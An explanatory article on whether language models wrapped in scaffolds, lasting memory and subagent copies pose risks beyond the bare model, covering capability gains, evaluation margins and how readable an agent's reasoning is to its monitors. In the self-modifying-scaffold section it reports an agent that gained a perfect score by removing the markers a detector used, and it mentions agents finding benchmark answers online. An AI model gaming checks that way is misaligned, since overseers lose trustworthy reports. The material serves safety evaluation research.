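# Does an AI model with external memory, copies of itself or scaffolding pose risks that the bare model does not?

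## What is a bare model, and what do memory, copies and scaffolding add to it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, but few consist of the model alone. Developers surround the model with an ordinary program, called a scaffold or harness, which builds the model's inputs, carries out the actions it requests and determines when to call it again. Many scaffolds also keep notes from one day to the next, or start more copies of the model to share the work. Together, the model and these additions form an augmented system. Researchers disagree about whether such a system poses dangers that the model alone does not. The answer affects what they should test and how people could contain a very capable AI.

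### The model on its own

Everything a model has learned is in its weights, billions of numbers that change during training but not during ordinary use.

Text reaches the network as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. In a single pass the network combines the tokens of its input with the weights, layer after layer, and arrives at a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely is this one to come next? In the usual notation it computes P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). A short piece of software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the lengthened text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, and the only thing that carries over from pass to pass is the text so far. (Engineers do keep some intermediate results to save computing, but those follow entirely from the text and the weights.)

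A bare model is the network answering one input at a time, with no tools, no lasting memory and no other copies running. One request and its answer make up a call, and the context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that a call can hold. When the answer ends, the call leaves no trace in the model. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls this "stateless".

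A chatbot can refer back to earlier remarks because the scaffold sends the whole conversation again with every new message. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where each request carries the full history so that the server doesn't need to store the conversation. If every exchange adds about the same amount of text, the tenth request carries ten times as much as the first, and the first ten together carry fifty-five times as much. The total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

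Suppose an online shop's payment program sometimes charges a customer twice. An engineer pastes the suspect eighty-line function into a bare model and asks what is wrong. The input to that call is the question and the function. The answer may well be a good guess, such as that the program resends a payment whenever the bank is slow to reply. But the model cannot open the other files or test a fix. If the engineer later types just "that didn't help", the new call contains only those three words.

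### A loop with tools, and a scratchpad

A tool is an action, such as opening a file or running a test, that the scaffold performs at the model's request. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of the tools and the user's request. If the output contains a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the input and calls the model again. The loop stops when an output contains an answer and no tool request. A model running in such a loop is an agent.

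Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described an early and very clear version of the loop in *ReAct*. They left the weights of PaLM-540B, a Google model, unchanged and let it search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer. They also expanded the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is anything expressible in language. An action âₜ from L is a thought. It does not affect the outside world or return an observation, but it lengthens the context from cₜ to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), so that later steps can build on it. On the question-answering tasks, each run repeated a fixed sequence of thought, action and observation.

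Such thoughts make up a scratchpad, which is text that a model writes and reads back while working on one task. Even a bare model without tools can use one, because chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, is a scratchpad that fits inside a single call. The scratchpad matters more when the model has tools, because a plan written at the third step can still affect what the model does at the ninetieth.

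In the shop, the scaffold now offers tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The input to the first call contains the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, a note about the working folder and the engineer's complaint. The model outputs a line of reasoning and a request to open the payment file. The input to the second call contains all of that plus the text of the file. By mid-afternoon the agent has run the tests forty times, and the input to each new call includes the output of all forty runs.

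The history cannot keep growing, because the context window has a limit. Bolin explains that Codex handles this by compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length. In an early version, the substitute was a plain-language summary. The newer substitute includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

### Memory that outlasts the task

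Compaction extends a single session, but a repair that runs until Friday needs lasting memory, which is stored information that remains after a task ends. The simplest kind is a folder of notes, like the one described in *Memory tool*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. The model requests operations such as viewing, creating or deleting a file, and the customer's software carries them out. A standing instruction tells the model to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context may be lost at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends setting up a progress log and a checklist in the first session, then reading both at the start of each later session and updating the log at the end.

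So on Monday evening the agent writes down that it has reproduced the double charge, that a longer waiting time made no difference, and that it suspects the code for repeated payments. Tuesday's first call contains the instructions, the tools and a request to carry on, but none of Monday's conversation. A call or two later the notes are in the input, and the agent knows only what they record about Monday's work.

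Notes work only while they are short. If the shop also has 4,000 old fault reports, far more text than fits in the window, the scaffold uses a searchable database. Software scores every stored report against the current task and copies the best few into the input, so the scoring rule determines which of the 4,000 reports the model receives. Generative Agents, a system of simulated characters that Sumers and colleagues use as an example, scored memories by how recent they were, how important the model had rated them and how close they were in meaning to the current situation.

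Several agents can also share one store, such as a project file that each loads when it starts. A sentence that one agent adds to the file is then in the input of every agent that starts later.

Some systems also keep a complete record. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores a log of every event outside both the model and the scaffold. If the scaffold crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last entry. As long as the log is kept, a task can continue for a week without any program or single run of the model lasting that long.

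The CoALA framework, proposed by Sumers and colleagues, classifies memory by its content rather than its file format. Its four kinds of memory come from older research on human and machine cognition, and the repair involves all four.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | In the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Material in active use, from which the scaffold builds the next input | The complaint, the current plan, the latest test result |
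| Episodic | Records of earlier experience | "Monday: longer waiting time, no effect" |
| Semantic | Knowledge about the world or the agent itself | "At busy hours the bank takes 31 seconds to reply" |
| Procedural | How to do things | The weights, the scaffold's code, a test script saved for reuse |

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference but finds that it has no separate rules for how facts and experiences should persist, even though it names them separately. The line about the bank should stay until somebody measures again, while the line about Monday's failed attempt should fade once the repair is over. A notes file that treats both alike will keep some things too long and lose others too early.

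An agent that writes to its procedural memory changes how it works. Sumers and colleagues judge this much riskier than adding a fact or an experience, because it can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert what its designers intended. They made this remark in passing, on general grounds, and did not test it with an experiment.

### Subagents and copies

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. By Wednesday the repair has three parts, and the main agent starts a subagent for each. One goes through the payment code, another the bank's technical manual, and the third the logs of 600 double charges.

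Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes what passes between a main agent and its subagents. A subagent ordinarily starts with a fresh context. It receives its own instructions, the task as the main agent worded it, its tools and, by default, the shared project file, but not the main agent's conversation or tool results. A "fork" instead starts with the main agent's whole conversation. In both cases, only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent. The subagent with the logs may read 90,000 lines and return one paragraph saying that every double charge followed a slow reply from the bank. If eleven of the 600 did not, and the paragraph leaves them out, no later call to the main agent will contain them unless something prompts it to ask.

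A copy is one of several separate runs of the same trained model. A subagent may be a copy, but Anthropic's software lets a developer choose a different Claude model for each subagent. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct groups of subagents, describes a main agent that decides during the task what role, model, tools and context each new subagent gets. Copies can also run without a main agent. A company may run thousands of them for separate customers, with no contact between the runs.

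### Where the model ends

So far this section has treated the model as fixed and the scaffold as an addition to it. That was close to true in 2022, when Yao and colleagues got the ReAct behaviour from an unaltered model by giving it a handful of written examples. It is less true now, because developers train models to work inside a scaffold. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presents the company's first model "natively trained" to continue across several context windows by compaction. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to split a task among up to 100 subagents, whose own weights stayed frozen throughout. Outsiders can hardly tell how common such training is. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found Kimi to be the only industrial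 case in its collection whose makers openly disclose it.

A newer model can also make part of a scaffold unnecessary. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, so they added context resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and Anthropic reports that the resets had become "dead weight".

The term "bare model" therefore describes a baseline for comparison more than anything in daily use. Researchers can still remove the tools, notes and copies, keep the same weights, and see what changes. But if the model learned to delegate in training, the tendency to delegate is in the weights, and removing the subagents only takes away the chance to act on it.

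### What "distinct risk" can mean

A scaffold may let people use an ability the model already had on a larger scale. A model that can spot the faulty repeat payment in one pasted function can, when run in a loop, look for the same fault in the code of a thousand shops, which would help a thief. How much the scale increases has to be measured case by case.

The system may also fail in a way the bare model cannot, because the bare model lacks the part that fails. Suppose Tuesday's notes wrongly state that the engineers have ruled out a fault in the database. Every session until Friday starts from that error. A bare model can make the same mistake, but it doesn't carry the mistake beyond that answer. In a small, harmless example from real runs, Yao and colleagues sorted 50 wrong answers from the ReAct agent, which could search Wikipedia, and 50 from the same model using chain of thought alone.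 Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought alone and none of the agent's, but 23% of the agent's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The exact shares are for a model from 2022, but it is still true that only a system with a search tool can have a search fail. The results also show that an addition can remove a type of failure, which discussions of risk tend to overlook.

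Messages between agents are another source of risk that a bare model does not face, because it receives no reports from other agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scans each subagent's report for text that imitates the scaffold's own control markers and neutralizes it before the parent agent reads the report.

A risk can also be called distinct because tests of the bare model don't rule it out. Suppose a developer tests a model with single questions, finds the answers harmless and releases it, and someone then runs it in a loop with a notes file. The resulting system may be no more dangerous than the model was, but the test is no longer evidence of that. AISafety.info, an introductory website, advises evaluators to build good scaffolds themselves because users certainly will. Doing so would make the test valid again but would not correct the false note in Tuesday's file, so it helps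 to keep the senses of "distinct risk" separate.

How serious the risks are depends on what kind of AI is inside the scaffold. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. A boxed AGI is kept in isolation, with only narrow, supervised channels to the world. An unboxed AGI can act on the world more directly, for instance over the internet.

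Some people think scaffolding only brings out what the model's weights already contain. Others think the whole system is a new source of risk, because loops, external memory and copies can produce behaviour that nobody would find by studying the model alone. And some expect a scaffolded system to be safer than a larger model of equal ability, because more of its reasoning passes through text that people can read.

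## How much more can the same model do inside a scaffold?

Testers can learn most of what they need from the bare model if scaffolds add little to what it can do, but if scaffolds add a great deal, a harmless result from the bare model is weak evidence that the model is safe inside a scaffold. The size of the gain therefore matters, as does whether it shrinks as models improve.

### A common unit for the gain

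A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Ten extra points on a mathematics benchmark and ten extra points on a quiz are not the same amount of progress, so it is hard to compare a calculator tool tested on one with a better prompt tested on the other. To make such improvements comparable, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted each one into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. More training compute fairly reliably produces a more able model. The compute-equivalent gain of a tool or prompt is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without it.

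Suppose a model trained with 1 unit of compute scores 40% on a benchmark, and the same model with a search tool scores 55%. Without the tool, models of the same family trained with 2, 5 and 10 units score 46%, 55% and 61%. A model without the tool therefore needs 5 units to reach 55%, so the gain from the tool is 5 ÷ 1 = 5. In general, the gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the original model and C′ is the training compute a model without the addition needs to match the improved score. Both models have to use their compute efficiently, or the ratio would partly measure wasted compute.

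For most additions, no comparable series of models existed. Davidson and colleagues searched published results for small models that, with an addition, beat larger models without it, and ran no experiments of their own. For example, Google trained versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion weights on the same amount of text. For a fixed amount of text, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the larger version took about 9 times as much (540/62). On school arithmetic problems, chain of thought improved the smaller version more than the increase in size did, so the estimated gain is equivalent to about 9 times as much training compute.

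The researchers sorted the additions into five kinds. Several involve fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that changes the model's weights, so the list covers more than scaffolding in the strict sense.

| Kind of addition | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model with a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
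| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A fine-tuned verifier rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

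Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of research the institute took part in, reports that some of these additions improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would, for less than 1% of the cost. The running costs in the last column are sometimes high, but they apply to each use. Davidson and colleagues point out that a single use costs very little compared with training a model, and they cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Someone who wants to do a harmful thing only once can therefore afford to pay eighty times the usual price.

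The figures are rough. Each holds for one benchmark, and an addition that helps a lot on one task may not help at all on another. Toolformer, for example, had a translation tool but got no better at translating. The measure also doesn't work when the bare model cannot do the task at all, so there is no ratio for some of the additions that matter most to safety. One agent in the survey controlled laboratory equipment and synthesised several substances, which no amount of extra training would let a bare model do.

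### Training or scaffolding?

In March 2024 METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, tested the effects of further training and scaffolding separately, which the survey had counted together. It used 195 tasks in twelve groups, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering questions that need research. First it tested successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which provided little more than a command line. The version that had only been through its main training on text completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions and call tools, completed 30%. That rise was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

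METR then kept the June 2023 version of the model and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, the agent proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. Success rose from 30% to 38%, too small a difference to rule out chance. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

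This contradicts Davidson and colleagues less than it seems to, because they counted extra training as an enhancement, and so would count the jump from 5% to 30% as one. This report treats it as a change to the model. METR's result suggests that a scaffold adds only modestly once a developer has competently trained the model to act as an agent. METR called its evidence inconclusive. It had spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's limited service, and its tasks did not test dangerous abilities.

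### One model, two scores

A later test, on ARC-AGI-3, showed a much larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which a player must work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation behind the benchmark ran the model in two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

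The Standard harness is deliberately plain and is the same for every company's models. It supplies the information needed to play, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compacts the history of long conversations. ARC Prize repeated the comparison at several reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

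| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting, and they used about half as many tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

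In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered an explanation for why keeping old reasoning makes so much difference, after the company looked into the poor results of an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. So at each turn the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support it.

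The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores is a real difference in what the same weights can do. But both harnesses run a loop and let the model keep notes, so the gap does not measure the difference between a bare model and an augmented system. The adapter kept text that the model had produced and contained no knowledge of the games. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so one could fairly say the Standard harness removes something the model had learned to rely on.

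Changing the model still raised the score more than changing the harness did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% in the same Standard harness, a difference of 55 points. The adapter had less room to raise the score, since nothing can score above 100%. ARC Prize notes that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

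### Comparisons on ordinary work

Studies of more ordinary tasks seem to disagree. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with two commercial products that their makers had tuned for their own models. It compared them by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an agent completes half the time. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result. The products may do better in their normal setting, where a person checks in on the work. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered follow-up help even though there was no user to respond.

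In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two other models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 0 to 8 percentage points across harnesses, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to forty.

Other tests have found wider gaps. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, by up to 11%, and the score of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks. A scaffold built for the task beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on repairing software. No scaffold was best for every model, since Claude models did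 better in one scaffold on a web-browsing benchmark and OpenAI's models did better in another.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a preregistered study, found the widest gap between scaffolds in a controlled comparison. GAIA's questions require web search, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a planner that hands its plan to an executor, and a trio of planner, actor and rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds when runs spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 when those runs were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap never exceeded 6 points.

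Some of that 28-point gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organise the work. The ReAct loop, which fell behind, had a browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off.

Perhaps elaborate scaffolding changes the success rate only a little once the model has a loop, a command line and a usable history, but the gap between two scaffolds can be very large when one lacks something the task depends on, such as search or the model's own earlier reasoning. None of these studies set out to test that explanation, but it would account for both METR's near-even result and Astra's 37-point gap.

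Scaffolds can also reduce cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard data and found cases where a specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. In their data, differences between scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than differences between models did. The exact ranking should not be given much weight, because the study used only one general scaffold as its baseline and the specialised ones may be overfitted to their benchmarks. But for large-scale misuse, a hundredfold fall in price may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

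### Do later models absorb the gain?

Scaffold gains may well be temporary. Scaffold builders find a trick that helps, then developers train the next model to do it unprompted, so building it into the scaffold no longer helps. METR's 2024 experiment fits this pattern, since OpenAI's training added about three times as many points as METR's work on the scaffold. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from chain of thought when they repeated their estimate with more recent models. Within a single Anthropic product, one Claude model needed context resets and the next did not.

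Software repair gives the clearest example. Starace cites an earlier forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out everything a model can do, using prompts, tools and scaffolds. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, beats both scores with far less elicitation, reaching 74% in *mini-swe-agent*, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code. SWE-bench now compares models in this scaffold, which gives them a command line and no special structure.

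This does not seem to be the full explanation, because stronger models should then gain less from a change of scaffold. Starace predicted that they would, but in his data the most capable Claude model gained the most on the harder questions. Other strong models have also improved a lot in new scaffolds. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard page for a test of reproducing scientific papers, records that Claude Opus 4.5 "drastically outperforms" its earlier result when run in Claude Code. The organisers corrected some grading errors and then declared the benchmark solved. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

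Both sides seem to be partly right. Training can teach a model habits that a scaffold would otherwise have to enforce, such as making a plan first or checking the work before handing it in, but it can't replace the resources a scaffold supplies. However much a model is trained, it won't have Monday's notes if the scaffold has deleted them, or today's bank records if it has no way to fetch them. A better model may also make better use of the resources it has.

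As models improve, the gain from scaffolding may also shift to harder tasks instead of disappearing. Excluding the spoiled runs, Opus 4.7's scores differed between scaffolds by only 3 points on GAIA's easier questions, but by 28 points on the harder ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, had a gap of 23 points on the easier questions. This is only a hint, because the numbers come from one study with uneven tools. If it holds up, scaffolds matter most for tasks at the edge of what a model can do, which is also where a dangerous new ability would first appear.

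Gundlach and colleagues think a continuing or growing role for scaffolds is more likely than future models making whatever tools they need. They present this as a personal view and give no argument for it. When discussing competition between AI companies separately, they speculate that a company could train a model inside its own scaffold while adjusting the scaffold to the model. The two might then improve together, and it would make less and less sense to attribute the gains to one or the other.

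### Scaffolds that a model rewrites

A scaffold is a program, so a model that can write programs can also try to improve its own scaffold. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Self-Taught Optimizer*. They began with a short "improver", which takes a program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Then they ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved other programs, and used the best one for the next round. With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds. With GPT-3.5, a less capable model, it got worse. The weights never changed, so the loop could only find better ways to use an ability the model already had.

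Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a larger version, the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, around a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. The parent reads records of its failures and proposes one change to its own code.
3. The changed agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
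4. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even when its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, with the model unchanged, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks in the experiment, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make, such as finer tools for viewing and editing files, or making several attempts at a repair and choosing among them. Keeping the weaker agents helped, because some of the best results descended from them. A version that built only on the latest agent improved far less. The final agent performed about as well as the best open scaffolds that people had built by hand. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, later scored higher on the full benchmark in the 100-line loop, without any search for a better scaffold.

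The *Darwin Gödel Machine* also reports a small case of something Sumers and colleagues had warned about, an agent subverting its designers' intentions by editing its own procedures. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. A bare model cannot do this, because it has no scaffold to edit.

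By September 2026 a model could build a good part of its own scaffold during a task. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it run code in a sealed-off environment. For each game, the model wrote its own programs to read the board, search for moves, make plans and keep notes. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to leave the sealed environment. When testers give such a model a plain scaffold that lets it run code, the model soon extends the scaffold with tools of its own.

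### Lower bounds and safety margins

When a model passes a test of a dangerous ability, we learn that it can do at least that much in that scaffold. A failure is weaker evidence, because somebody may later build a scaffold in which the model succeeds. Many failures also have little to do with the model. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks that Kapoor and colleagues examined on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

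Testers have to read the records of successful runs too, because a score is a lower bound on ability only if the agent did the work itself. The same logs contained eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers online.

Evaluators can respond by testing with strong scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues advise running the model in several scaffolds and taking the best result to find a system's maximum ability, since a scaffold that suits a Claude model may hold back an OpenAI model. This raises the lower bound on the model's ability, but it cannot cover scaffolds that do not exist yet. That limitation matters most once the weights have been openly released or stolen, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model when a better scaffold appears.

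METR's example protocol for testing therefore adds a safety margin for improvements that the developer, or a reckless or malicious outsider, might make before the next round of tests. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures start at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. The compute-equivalent gain can illustrate the buffer's size. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at the level of a bare model trained with 100 units of compute, and testers expect new additions over the coming year to be worth a fivefold increase in training compute. Precautions should then start with models at the 20-unit level (100 ÷ 5). If the additions turn out to be worth a twentyfold increase, precautions should have started at 5 units.

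Nobody can yet say with confidence which factor to use. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the 2023 survey into a forecast and concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well different additions combine, and on benchmarks closer to dangerous abilities. Newer results make the choice harder. A margin based on METR's 8 points from 2024 would have been far too small for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, while one based on Astra's 37 points would be too large for most of the coding comparisons. All of these figures measure what a single agent can do. They don't include the added output of many copies or show whether a system still behaves safely in a new scaffold.

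## Does writing its reasoning down make an augmented system safer?

A scaffold that keeps a model's reasoning in text gives its overseers something to read. Suppose the shop's repair agent is about to delete some payment records so that a test will pass. If its scratchpad mentions the plan, a person or a second model reading along can stop the deletion. Some researchers go further and argue that a modest model in a good scaffold is safer than a larger model that can do the same work. Their argument depends on three claims:

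1. A model cannot reason through many steps without writing some of them down.
2. The written steps mean what they appear to mean.
3. When developers get more ability from scaffolds, they have less need of larger models that are harder to read.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which every token passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but it can't start until the layer below has finished. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in today's leading models at probably around 100. A pass uses the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. Because results move only upward, the model can get a conclusion from the top layer back to the bottom only by turning it into a token, which the next pass takes as input.

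Suppose a 60-layer model writes 10,000 tokens while working on a problem. It can carry out 60 × 10,000 = 600,000 layer-steps, each building on the one before. But the reasoning has to pass through a written token after every 60 layer-steps, so the longest stretch that nobody can read is about 60 layer-steps.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) connects this picture to mathematical results about circuits. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations that feed into one another, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. Extra processors can speed up parallel work, but they can't shorten that path. Theorists have proved that a shallow circuit can reproduce whatever a transformer of fixed depth computes in one pass. Depending on the assumptions, the circuit's depth stays constant or grows only with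 the logarithm of the input's length. If widely believed conjectures hold, circuits that shallow cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time, such as planning a sequence of actions when each action changes the odds of what happens next.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer gains very little from a chain of thought if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number can grow as a polynomial of that length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, including the planning problem.

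Dale Schuurmans proved that a Google language model connected to an external memory can simulate a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program. He left the model's weights unchanged and used a simple program to read and write the memory. Given unlimited memory and time, the combined system could compute anything that any computer can.

These theorems leave much open. Merrill and Sabharwal showed what a model can do with some setting of its weights, but training may not produce that setting. In Schuurmans's construction, the model only had to follow simple rules spelled out in its prompts. A tiny program could do the same, so universality in this sense doesn't indicate danger. The limits on a single pass apply as inputs grow arbitrarily long. They don't establish whether a particular 60-layer model could plan a particular break-in without writing anything down,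 because it might have learned a shortcut. The proofs also allow the tokens to be arbitrary symbols, so the written steps need not make sense to a person.

### Measuring the unread part

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computing steps a system can take without passing through a form people can read. Counting layers gives a rough idea of it, but engineers disagree about what makes a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. For a network that computes a function f, they define

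Depth(f) = min over circuits C ( max over paths P in C ( length of P ) ),

where C ranges over all circuits of moderate size that compute f. Without the limit on size, a gigantic table of every possible input and its correct output would count as a very shallow circuit.

To get the *opaque* depth, they mark some points in the computation as readable, usually the written tokens, and take the longest path that runs from one readable point to another without meeting a third. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is practically hopeless. They instead construct one circuit that works and measure it, which gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, with T standing for the number of tokens in the text, the bounds are:

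| Model | Bound for a text of T tokens | Bound at the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly matters. Doubling it adds 20 steps to the largest model's bound of more than 11,000.

Which points count as readable matters far more, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, first published in September 2026. Under their rule, a point counts as readable if three conditions hold. The model must have started out, as a result of its main training, producing material there that people can understand. Developers must not have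 added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens with no human meaning. They must also not have altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data, such as a code for its internal numbers.

For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers to represent each token and a text of S tokens, they estimate the depth at roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072 comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. They found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and they found that depth has grown slowly over recent years. Developers have obtained longer reasoning by having models write more.

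The table below uses layer-steps again because they are easier to picture than elementary operations. It compares different ways for the system to carry its intermediate results, using the model with 60 layers and 10,000 steps.

| How intermediate results travel | Longest unread chain, in layer-steps |
|---|---|
| Written tokens | About 60 |
| Written tokens, with text notes and text messages between copies | About 60 |
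| Written tokens, but each passes through the whole stack twice before the model writes it | About 120 |
| Unreadable internal numbers, fed back in place of written tokens | About 600,000 |
| An unreadable memory that the model reads and updates at every step | Towards 600,000, and further with every later task |

### Hidden notes and hidden messages

Sheffield and colleagues examine several common scaffolding additions, including a text summary that replaces old history, text memories, and text messages between agents. None of them makes the unread chain longer than a single pass. The repair agent's notes let its reasoning run from Monday to Friday, and the engineer can read everything that passes from one day to the next.

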